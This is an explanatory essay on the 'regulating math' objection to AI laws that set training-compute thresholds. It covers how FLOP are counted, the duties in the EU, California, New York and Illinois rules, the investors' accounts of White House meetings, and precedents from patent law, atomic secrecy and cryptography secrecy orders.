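# The "regulating math" objection to AI rules based on training compute

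## How laws count the computation used to train AI

A compute threshold in a law on artificial intelligence is a set number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. When a company exceeds that number, the law either covers the company or presumes that it should have extra duties for that model. The European Union set its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a one followed by 25 zeros. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

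Critics object that such laws regulate mathematics, or a general-purpose technology, rather than harmful conduct. In 2024 the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, quoted in ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, complained about limits on "how much math you're allowed to do". The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun and many advocates of open-source software have raised related objections. Defenders reply that the laws use the threshold only to identify a rare industrial activity, training very large models, and that the duties apply to that activity. Much of this dispute depends on what the laws count, how large 10²⁶ is, and what a company above the threshold has to do.

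### Operations, totals and speeds

Computers store most fractional numbers in a form close to scientific notation, with a few significant digits and an exponent that sets where the point goes. Programmers call these floating-point numbers because the exponent lets the point move. One floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single calculation on them, such as 2.5 × 0.31 or 2.5 + 0.31. Chips can also do arithmetic on whole numbers, and the American state laws count both kinds of operation. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, note that developers currently train mostly with floating-point operations.

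Training takes so many operations because the computer repeats a long series of multiplications for every token (a word or fragment of a word) in the training text, which for a large model runs to trillions of tokens. A language model consists largely of tables of numbers, called parameters or model weights, which start out random. The computer turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers, multiplies that list by one table, multiplies the result by the next, and continues through the model until it predicts the next token. Then it compares the prediction with the actual next token, works out which way each parameter should move to reduce the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly. Multiplying the tables accounts for nearly all of the arithmetic. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that supported California's first bill, told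 the Associated Press that the models are mostly "just multiplying big tables of numbers together".

Suppose a computer multiplies a list of three numbers by a table with three rows and two columns. To get the first number of the result, it multiplies each number in the list by the matching entry in the first column and adds up the products. It does the same with the second column to get the second number. This takes six multiplications, one for each entry in the table, and six additions if the running totals start at zero. Each entry in a table therefore requires two operations every time a list is multiplied by the table.

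Training compute is the total number of these operations performed during training. It differs from a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second and written in this field as FLOP/s. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. If it runs for a week at that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A single A100 would need roughly 10,000 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and ten thousand of them would need about a year. Real training runs are slower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

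People often confuse the total number of operations with the number per second, partly because the abbreviation "FLOPS" can stand for either. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News in September 2024 gave the American threshold as 10²⁶ operations per second, or 100 septillion calculations "each second", and made the same mistake about the European law. A machine that fast would match 320 billion A100s. Covington's *California Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2024), a law firm's summary of the state's first bill, also gives the threshold "per second".

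The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, included both a total number of operations and a speed, which may have added to the confusion. It used a total of 10²⁶ operations to define the models it covered, and a speed of 10²⁰ operations per second to define the computing clusters whose operators had to check on their customers. A cluster running continuously at that speed would take a little under twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

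### Estimating a model's total

Outsiders can estimate training compute without access to the developer's machines, provided they know two numbers. The usual formula is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data, counting a token again each time the model sees it.

The six comes from three multiplications at each table, each taking two operations per table entry. The first is done when the model runs a token forward to get the prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. The other two are done when working backward from the error, which takes about four. One finds how the error depends on the parameters in that table, and the other finds how it depends on the numbers that came into it. The formula leaves out some smaller computations. It also counts every parameter for every token, so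 for models that send each token through only a fraction of their tables, N should include only the parameters that a token uses.

Meta disclosed both numbers for Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in July 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is almost four times the European threshold and a little over a third of the American one. Meta would have had to train a model of the same size on about 41 trillion tokens to pass 10²⁶.

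One can also estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the time they ran and the share of that speed they achieved. The two methods rarely agree exactly, and Heim and Koessler point out that no standard method exists. They don't think the details matter much at present. The compute used to train the largest models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, so an error of a factor of two equals about six months of growth.

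Deciding which training to count is harder. After the main training run, called pre-training, developers usually fine-tune the model (train it further on selected data) and use reinforcement learning (train it on its own scored attempts). Heim and Koessler would exclude both. In their 2024 figures, fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much computation as pre-training, and at most about 14% among large models. They add that other companies repeatedly fine-tune the same model, so counting fine-tuning would require a new measurement each time.

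Legislators chose to count more than the original training run. A recital in the EU's law includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. California's current law, SB 53 (archived in full as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), counts the original run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. New York and Illinois use the same wording. Developers now use far more computation for reinforcement learning than they did in 2024, so the choice makes more difference than one would expect from the 1% figure.

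The Associated Press reported in September 2024 that no publicly available model exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. At fourfold growth a year, a developer starting from Llama 3.1 405B would pass that level about eight months later, in early 2025, which is roughly when the first model did. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, used several times 10²⁶ FLOP, and that Grok 4, released that July, used about 5 × 10²⁶. Epoch based these estimates on public information about xAI's chips and training, and xAI has not published a count. If the trend has held, the largest runs of late 2026 would be somewhere near 10²⁷ FLOP.

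### What the laws require

Each of the six rules below uses the number of operations as a trigger, a fact that brings someone under the law. The regulated conduct, which is what the law then requires, forbids or makes conditional, differs considerably from rule to rule. None of the six is a compute cap, a rule that forbids training above a set number of FLOP.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Second condition | Status, December 2026 | Main duties | Any ban on training? |
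|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ | None | Revoked | Notify the federal government; report security measures and safety-test results | No |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵, as a presumption | None | In force | Notify the European Commission; evaluate the model; reduce risks; report serious incidents; maintain cybersecurity | No |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10²⁶ | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed | Safeguards and a safety protocol before training; yearly audits; incident reports | No, but a ban on use or release at unreasonable risk |
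| California SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million, for the fuller duties | In force since 1 January 2026 | Transparency and incident reports; large developers also publish and follow a safety framework | No |
| New York RAISE Act (2025, amended 2026) | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million, for the fuller duties | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Close to SB 53, with faster incident reports | Only if a large developer has not filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of costs |
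| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million, for the fuller duties | Signed; takes effect in 2027 and 2028 | Close to New York's, plus yearly outside audits | Same filing and payment rule as New York |

President Biden signed the executive order in October 2023 and used a Korean War-era law to make companies report to the Commerce Department. According to Heim and Koessler, a company had to tell the government about any current or planned work on a model above the threshold, describe how it protected the model weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Companies did not need permission to train. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

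The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a September 2026 survey of compute rules, lists the threshold as in force.

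State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 changed substantially on its way through the legislature. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the bill as it stood that March, describes a stricter version. Before training a model, a developer had to determine whether it could reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities. If it could not, it had to put safeguards in place, and the bill banned it from starting training while an unreasonable risk remained that someone would use those capabilities to cause a critical harm. This draft had no cost condition, and it also covered models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations if developers could expect similar performance from them.

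The text that the legislature passed in August no longer included the ban on training. It now covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A separate threshold applied to companies that fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million. Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and adopt a written safety protocol.

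The bill's prohibition applied after training. A developer could not release a model, or use it for much beyond training and testing, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. When a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, according to *California Senate Bill 1047* on the legislative tracker BillSponsor.

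Newsom then convened an expert working group, and SB 53 grew out of its June 2025 report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the official analysis of the bill, calls it "much narrower than its predecessor". SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (UC Davis Graduate School of Management, *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*).

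The law defines anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations as a "frontier developer". Frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model, covering details such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Large frontier developers must also publish, and comply with, a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. According to the committee's analysis,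 the state sets no standard for the framework's content. Civil penalties run to $1 million per violation, and the penalty clause names only large frontier developers.

A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training with the intention of using that much computation, so the law can apply to it before the total passes 10²⁶. The definition refers to computation that the developer itself has used or intends to use, so a firm that lightly adapts someone else's very large model seems to fall outside it. Changing the threshold would take a new law. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether the legislature should update it. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covers.

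New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the original text identified covered developers by their spending on compute, and that the agreed amendment replaced this test with the $500 million revenue test. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats much of SB 53 word for word, but it shortens the general deadline for incident reports to 72 hours, raises the maximum penalty for repeat violations to $3 million and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

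Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2026), describes it as largely modelled on the other two laws. The Act adds a requirement that no other state had imposed on AI developers. From 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, and must publish the report with redactions. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also mentions bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that centre on published safety frameworks.

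New York and Illinois place one condition on training itself. In both states, from January 2027, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, and it must pay its share of the cost of administering the law. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, principal owners and contact people. The statutes don't list the model's size or abilities among the required disclosures, though the agencies may ask for more, and neither provision requires official approval before training. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus any fees it owes.

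## The claim that these laws regulate mathematics

The best-known complaints about "regulating math" came from Ben Horowitz and Marc Andreessen, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, in the summer of 2024, when Biden's executive order was in force and SB 1047 was moving through the California legislature. On 16 July the firm posted Horowitz and Andreessen's podcast *Trump Vs. Biden* (2024), in which the two men explained why they would support Donald Trump for president. One topic in a chapter list in FinTech Weekly is an executive order "limiting math operations in AI", though the order required reports and did not limit operations.

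Horowitz's own example that summer was medical. ABC News quotes him asking of 10²⁶ operations, "what if that's the size of the model you need to, like, cure cancer?" He also argued that officials who limited "how much math you're allowed to do" wrongly assumed that only a handful of big companies would ever make the most capable models, and that those companies would jump through whatever "flaming hoops" the government set up. On the July podcast, which Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes, he said that the White House had apparently "never heard of distillation", a way of training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation does help small companies catch up, but it uses relatively little computation, which would tend to keep them below a threshold.

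Scott Wiener, SB 1047's sponsor, answered the firm by letter that summer. He called the threshold "a clear way to exclude" from safety testing the many models that, on current evidence, could not cause critical harm. Horowitz described the threshold as a cap, but by Wiener's account it leaves most developers alone.

Both investors have money at stake. Their firm manages funds that invest in AI companies, Andreessen has sat on Meta's board for years, and Common Dreams puts the spending of the firm and its founders on the 2026 midterm elections at $115 million. These interests are a reason for caution about their account of private meetings, which outsiders can't check, but they have no bearing on whether the investors' argument is sound.

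### The White House meetings

In May 2024 Horowitz and Andreessen met senior White House staff in Washington. On the July podcast they said the officials they met included Jeff Zients, the chief of staff, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary. Their published accounts of what happened next don't name the official who said it.

Fortune (2024) reported an early version of the claim the day after the podcast appeared. The investors said they had warned the administration that regulating AI by technology, rather than by application, might lead to a ban on certain kinds of higher mathematics. According to Andreessen, who called his account "verbatim", the official replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era and would classify "any area of math that we think is leading in a bad direction". Andreessen said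 he could not tolerate the idea of "linear algebra being declared a state secret". Linear algebra includes the matrix multiplications used to train AI models.

Andreessen discussed the meetings again in December 2024, in an interview with the journalist Bari Weiss. The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* discloses that he had given at least $4.5 million to pro-Trump groups and was a small early investor in The Free Press. He called the meetings "absolutely horrifying", according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024), and said he left believing that officials wanted the government to control AI.

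A month later he told the story to the New York Times, in an interview that Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing* quotes at length. This time he recalled asking how anyone could ban open-source AI when it was "just math and code on the internet". The official's answer, now conditional, was that the government had classified areas of physics during the Cold War and would do the same for mathematics or AI if it needed to.

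Horowitz gave his fullest account of the exchange on a podcast in February 2026. He recalled telling the official that AI is mathematics at its core, so anyone who restricts models is regulating mathematics. "Either you're outlawing parts of math or you're saying you can't do enough math," he said, in excerpts published as The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz*. Horowitz said the official replied, "Yes, we can do that", and cited the nuclear physics of the 1940s, some of which is still secret. The firm's page for the episode, Horowitz, Diamandis and colleagues' *Ben Horowitz* (2026), shortens his side of the exchange to "regulating AI means regulating math".

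In the July 2024, January 2025 and February 2026 versions, an official compares AI to classified physics. He says what the government will do in the 2024 version, what it would do if necessary in the 2025 version, and what it could do in the 2026 version, so Andreessen's two versions can't both be word for word. In all three, the precedent he cites is secrecy, a power to stop people from publishing research. None of the versions of his reply mentions 10²⁶ or any other amount of computation.

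### What others have said about the meetings

The closest to an official answer came from Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, in The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025). Klein played him a clip in which Andreessen describes officials planning to leave AI to two or three large companies under government control, with no start-ups. Buchanan said he had met Andreessen once but did not know whether Andreessen was describing that meeting. He remembered Andreessen raising concerns about start-ups and competition. He pointed to the administration's record, including a long section on competition in the executive order and a purchasing memo that told agencies to buy AI from a wide variety of vendors. He accepted that the economics of scale favour big companies, but said the administration had worked against this.

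Buchanan also said that the administration "did not put anything close to regulation in place", apart from requiring companies to share their safety-test results, which some chief executives estimated had taken one employee a day. He also mentioned a government report from around July 2024 that found no evidence yet to justify restricting open-weight models. The report came about two months after the meeting at which, by Andreessen's account, officials said that the days of freely releasing code on the internet were over. It is good evidence of the administration's policy, but weaker evidence of what was said at the meeting. The clip ended before the remark about physics, so Buchanan neither confirmed nor denied it.

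Sullivan described his approach in August 2025, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*. He said he had met investors among many others, and that nobody could be confident about the right rules while the technology's course was so uncertain. He was speaking generally, not about the May meeting.

Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation* reported that Weiss also asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about Andreessen's account. According to TechCrunch, Altman replied that he had been in meetings with the administration and other companies and had never heard of a plan to let only a few companies build AI. But he was talking about different meetings from Andreessen's, and OpenAI would presumably have been one of the few companies allowed to build AI.

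In March 2026, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, replied "True" to a recirculated clip of Andreessen (MRC Free Speech America, 2026). Sacks was an investor outside government in 2024, and his post cited no source, so it is hard to treat his reply as independent confirmation of what Andreessen said.

Andreessen and Horowitz are therefore the only source for the remark about classifying mathematics. Their account may well be accurate, at least in outline. If so, the remark is evidence of what one official thought the government could do, but finding out what the laws do still requires reading them.

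Techdirt instead accuses the two men of inconsistency. In June 2026 the Trump administration made Anthropic temporarily withdraw two models and had OpenAI limit the release of another. Techdirt considers this far more restrictive than anything Biden proposed, and found no public protest from either investor. This may be evidence about their motives, but an argument can be correct even if the people making it apply it selectively.

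### The argument in steps

Without the anecdote, the objection comes to this:

1. Training an AI model is arithmetic.
2. Arithmetic is general-purpose and harmless in itself.
3. A law should address harmful conduct.
4. A compute threshold addresses arithmetic.
5. So a law built on a compute threshold has the wrong object.

Supporters of thresholds can agree that training consists of arithmetic. Aguirre, the physicist who campaigned for SB 1047, even sees this as an advantage, because anything so uniform is simple to measure. But the claim that these laws regulate mathematics requires training to be nothing more than arithmetic, which Aguirre does not grant. If training only consists of arithmetic, a legislature might also describe a training run as the manufacture of a product and regulate it as that.

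Horowitz's cancer example supports the premise that arithmetic is general-purpose and harmless. Models for curing cancer and for designing weapons are trained with the same kind of multiplications, so a count of operations alone can't show which model is harmful. This doesn't establish that the operations are harmless. A single multiplication is harmless, but the conclusion also depends on 10²⁶ of them being harmless when a company arranges them to produce one particular model.

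The premise about harmful conduct concerns what laws are for. Horowitz also argues for waiting to regulate until "things start happening that do need regulation". On the July podcast he compared earlier action to outlawing cars because someone might one day build a 500-mile-an-hour car that nobody can control. One can accept the premise without accepting his view on timing. A speed limit, for example, addresses dangerous driving and applies before anyone has crashed.

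Most of the difficulty comes from the word "addresses", which must keep one meaning throughout for the argument to be valid. If it means that a count of operations brings a developer under the law, the premise about thresholds is true, since all six rules described earlier use the count as a trigger. But the principle about harmful conduct must then cover triggers too, so that no law may apply to anyone until they have done something harmful. That would rule out even a tax that starts at a certain income, because earning the income harms nobody. If "addresses" means instead that the law restricts arithmetic itself, the principle need not cover triggers, but the critic has to find a law that forbids or limits arithmetic.

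### Three claims that share a phrase

People who say that a law "regulates math" may be making any of three claims, and Horowitz and Andreessen have made all of them.

Sometimes they mean that the government is restricting mathematical knowledge, as in Andreessen's fear that linear algebra could become a state secret and Horowitz's phrase about "outlawing parts of math". When interviewers asked him about classified physics in 2026, Horowitz called restricting knowledge "a very dangerous idea in general". A compute law would restrict knowledge only if it stopped someone from learning, teaching, publishing or using some piece of mathematics, for instance by forbidding researchers to publish a training algorithm. The amount of computation would hardly matter, because keeping a theorem secret withholds it from people regardless of how much computing power they have. The story about the White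 House supports only this claim, and only as a report of what officials had in mind.

Horowitz's other phrases, "how much math you're allowed to do" and "you can't do enough math", imply that people may use any mathematics they like, but only up to a certain amount. That would be true if a law set a ceiling on training, or if the duties above the threshold were so expensive or unpredictable that developers stayed below it in practice. A reader can check the statutes for a ceiling. To show that the duties work like one, a critic would need evidence of what developers do, such as training runs that companies abandoned or deliberately kept just under 10²⁶. The cancer example depends on the same evidence, because it counts against a law only if the duties would stop the laboratory that needed the model.

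The third complaint is that these laws regulate a general technology when they ought to regulate its harmful uses. The two investors made this complaint when they contrasted technology with application at the White House, and Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun have made it too. It has little to do with mathematics, since someone could object in the same way to a law on electric motors. For the complaint to succeed, the harm would have to arise mainly in particular applications, where lawmakers could address it in time and hold the right people responsible. Duties on the original developer would also have to add little, or impose burdens that outweigh the harm they prevent. Whether these conditions hold depends on how AI causes harm and who can prevent it, not on the wording of any statute.

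A law could fit one of these descriptions and not the others. A compute cap would limit the amount of computation but still let people publish any theorem. A secrecy order could suppress a method without limiting anyone's total operations. A duty to publish a safety framework might regulate the technology without limiting computation or suppressing a method. In Fortune's account, Horowitz and Andreessen connect two of the claims by predicting that a government that regulates AI as a technology may eventually have to ban some of the mathematics. Their support for this prediction is the official's reported remark.

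## Mathematical knowledge and the act of computing

The rule for multiplying two tables of numbers is a mathematical truth, and no government can repeal it or use it up. People communicate the rule in lectures, papers and code, and a government can punish them for doing so. Machines carry out the multiplications, which takes chips, electricity and time. An A100 chip draws about 400 watts, so 10²⁶ operations on A100s running at top speed would use about 36 million kilowatt-hours, which is more than 3,000 American homes use in a year.

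A compute threshold counts operations that machines perform. A student can work out on paper what a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost, publish an algorithm for it and teach it to a class without coming under any of the six rules described earlier. Those rules affect communication mostly by making companies disclose things such as safety frameworks and incidents. SB 1047's ban on risky releases would have gone further, because it could have stopped a company from publishing model weights. The filing rules in New York and Illinois put a condition on the computing itself, as a compute cap would. Some rules on secrecy and research do restrict mathematical knowledge.

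### Software made of arithmetic

All software works by doing arithmetic, so a critic who answers that a law about what the machine does is a law about arithmetic would have to say the same of any law about what software does.

If being made of arithmetic exempted an activity from the law, no government could regulate bank payments, electronic theft, missile guidance or automated trading. When someone pays for groceries, a bank's computer subtracts a number from one balance and adds it to another. A program that steals from the account does the same, but adds the number to the thief's balance. A missile's guidance computer adds up measured accelerations to get the missile's speed, adds up the speeds to get its position, and calculates how far to turn the fins. An automated trading program compares prices and calculates the size of an order. A program that misleads other traders by placing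 orders its owner means to cancel uses the same kinds of calculation as an honest one.

American courts have not accepted such an exemption. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of possible limits on AI, describes a federal appeals court decision upholding a requirement that the sellers of a trading program register with the commodities regulator. It also cites a case in which prosecutors charged an engineer with illegally exporting nuclear simulation software. He argued that code is speech, but the court let the charge stand. In Mark and Scher's reading, judges in such cases disagree about whether software is speech but agree that the government may regulate what it does.

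Horowitz and Andreessen don't want the exemption either, since the applications they would rather see regulated consist of arithmetic too.

The premise can be repaired, though, by limiting it to rules defined by arithmetic alone. A trading rule is about orders, customers and markets, and would apply in the same way to a clerk with a pencil. A rule on missile guidance is about missiles. The arithmetic inside the software is incidental to both, whereas a compute threshold is defined only by a count of operations. This is a much better argument than the original, because someone can accept the laws on theft, missiles and trading and still object to a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

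The repaired premise is right about the number but omits that the statutes count only operations used to train an AI model. A weather service that used 10²⁶ operations on conventional forecasts would not become a "frontier developer" in California. The operations are also events in a data centre that somebody pays for, much like kilowatt-hours. A law that covers power stations above a certain output doesn't restrict physics just because it uses a physical quantity.

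The remaining objection, which underlies Horowitz's cancer example, is that the amount of compute used to train a model doesn't show whether it is dangerous or harmless. That objection would apply equally to a law that counted kilowatt-hours or dollars, so it isn't specific to mathematics.

### Formulas in patent law

Patent law has had to separate mathematics from its uses for decades, and both sides can quote it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Gottschalk v. Benson* (1972) concerned a method for converting numbers from binary-coded decimal to ordinary binary. Binary-coded decimal stores each digit separately, so 53 becomes 0101 0011, a five followed by a three. Ordinary binary stores the whole number, as 110101. The Court noted that the inventors' claims were not limited to any particular technology or machine. It refused to allow the patent because the formula had no substantial practical use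 except on a digital computer, so a patent on that use would have "wholly pre-empt[ed]" the formula.

Six years later, in *Parker v. Flook*, an inventor claimed a narrower method that left some uses of his formula free. The U.S. Supreme Court recounted that the patent examiner still objected that he was in effect seeking a patent on "the formula or mathematics itself", and it refused this patent too.

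In *Diamond v. Diehr* (1981) the Supreme Court allowed, by five votes to four, a patent on a process for moulding rubber. A computer kept measuring the temperature inside the mould, recalculated the curing time with a well-known equation, and opened the press at the right moment. The patent would stop competitors from curing rubber in that way, but anyone could still use the equation for something else. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014) the Court unanimously rejected patents on a computerised way of settling financial trades through an intermediary. It held that using an ordinary computer to carry out an abstract idea does not make the idea patentable.

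A defender of thresholds could compare a training run to the rubber press, since both use a formula to make a product. A critic could reply with *Alice* that mathematics on a computer is still mathematics. Neither comparison settles much, because a patent is a right to stop other people from using an invention. Courts keep formulas out of patents so that everyone can use them, but other laws still apply to what people do with them. CLS Bank, which won the 2014 case, settles currency trades between banks. The method in the case was too abstract to patent, but the Federal Reserve still supervises the bank's settlement business.

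### Atomic secrets

The official in Horowitz's and Andreessen's accounts cited nuclear physics, a field in which the United States did restrict knowledge. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) covers much of this history. German scientists discovered nuclear fission in late 1938, and the news spread quickly. Physicists began the secrecy themselves, and in April 1940 American scientists agreed not to publish papers that might help Germany build a bomb.

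Withholding results seems to have hindered German scientists. Mark and Scher quote a history of classification on one withheld result, which showed that carbon would work well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists measured carbon wrongly and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading nuclear physicists no longer appeared in American and British journals. He concluded that the research had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb.

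After World War II, the American government published a general description of the science behind the atomic bomb but kept the technical details secret, including even basic physical properties of the heavy elements. The first draft of the Atomic Energy Act, in December 1945, would have protected the free exchange of basic science and let the government restrict only related technical information. After news of Soviet spying broke, a Senate committee abandoned that distinction.

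The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called "Restricted Data". It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material for power, except what the new Atomic Energy Commission decided was safe to publish. A document ordinarily becomes classified only when an official decides to classify it, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone writes it down or thinks of it, which is why lawyers call it "born secret" or "born classified". As the media lawyer James Goodale explained in *‘Born Classified’* (1979), the government does not have to show that anyone took or leaked the information from it. Zhang and Henderson report in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the government even classified the work of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 from public sources. The criminal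 penalties are narrower, applying to people who disclose the data intending to harm the United States, or with reason to believe that the disclosure will harm it or help a foreign nation.

The claim that the government classified whole areas of physics has some basis but is exaggerated. Congress did drop its protection for basic science, and for a time the secrets included measurements that any physicist would call fundamental. But the definition covers weapons, fissionable material and reactors, which leaves out much of nuclear physics. Scientists had published the discovery of fission and much of the theory before the war, and both remained public. In 1954 Congress rewrote the Act to share more of the data with industry, and officials have since declassified much of it. The Senate committee that wrote the 1946 Act expected secrecy to work only for a while, because "the book of nature is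 open" to careful readers everywhere.

The government tested its power over private citizens in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had figured out how a hydrogen bomb works and written about it for the magazine *The Progressive*. The editors sent the article to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. The department asked them to remove the technical parts, and when they refused, the government sued.

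In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin blocked publication of the article. He accepted that some of the information was already public, but found that the article also contained concepts vital to the bomb that were not. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing it might help to bring about a nuclear war, a mistake nobody could correct.

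Warren also distinguished knowing how to build a bomb from building one. He wrote that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb takes a large, sophisticated industry and a group of skilled scientists. But he worried that it might let a medium-sized country "move faster". The knowledge could save a government with the right factories from years of mistakes.

The injunction did not keep the information secret. Other newspapers published it, the government dropped its case, and the article appeared in November 1979, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. No higher court ruled on whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. At a hearing in March 1980, an Energy Department official maintained that the Atomic Energy Act had worked. Representative Paul McCloskey replied that it "didn't suppress the information", according to the House Committee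 on Government Operations.

### Secrecy orders on cryptography

Cryptography is a closer precedent than physics for the fear that mathematics could be made secret, although the reported official did not mention it. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a defence agency can have the Patent Office forbid an inventor to disclose an invention. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes how the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, clashed with academic researchers in the late 1970s.

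In October 1977 a foundation linked to the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device that George Davida, a professor there, had invented. Six months later the Patent Office issued Davida a secrecy order. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he told anyone but federal agents how the device worked. The order gave no reason or duration. A group of inventors in Seattle received another secrecy order for an inexpensive device that scrambled voices on the radio.

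Both cases caused a public outcry, and the Patent Office lifted the orders in June and October 1978. *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock* (Bremer, 1978), by the patent lawyer who had handled the Wisconsin application, suggests that the university got its order lifted through its own approaches to the government, without using the official appeal procedure.

Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, called the Davida order a bureaucratic error because the material had already been published. He defended the voice scrambler order. His reviewers had disagreed about that case, and he had chosen secrecy himself because he thought doubtful cases should be decided that way.

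However, the power applied only to people who wanted a patent. Inman said that if Davida had published his idea in an academic journal instead, there would have been no question of a secrecy order. Inman wanted to close this gap, and in 1978 he told the journal *Science* that the NSA would like powers similar to those in the Atomic Energy Act, which would have let it classify private research on codes.

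He did not get them. The House committee found no law that gave the NSA control over cryptographic research, and "no shred of evidence" that private ideas in the field were born classified. The powers that did exist still made it uneasy. It found that, as of 1980, no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate. The NSA and a group of academics agreed on a voluntary system in which researchers could send the agency their papers before publication. By Wallerstein's count, it had handled about 46 papers by 1982. The NSA had concerns about two, which it resolved with the authors. Davida, who sat on the group, voted against the plan, partly because he feared a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

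The United States has therefore forbidden people to disclose applied mathematics in peacetime, though it soon backed down in these two cases. The amount of computation made no difference. Davida's device and the scrambler would have run on cheap electronics, and the NSA worried that other people might learn how they worked.

### Proposals to classify AI research

Some researchers now want governments to treat parts of AI research the same way, and the complaint about restricting knowledge applies directly to these proposals.

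Existing law may already restrict a small part of AI. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that gives a user instructions for building a nuclear weapon may be communicating Restricted Data, even if the answer was assembled from public sources. An open-weight model that contains such information might be born secret, because its developer can't filter the answers once other people have the weights. This would depend on the weapons information in the model, so it could apply to a model trained with far less than 10²⁶ FLOP and not to a much larger one.

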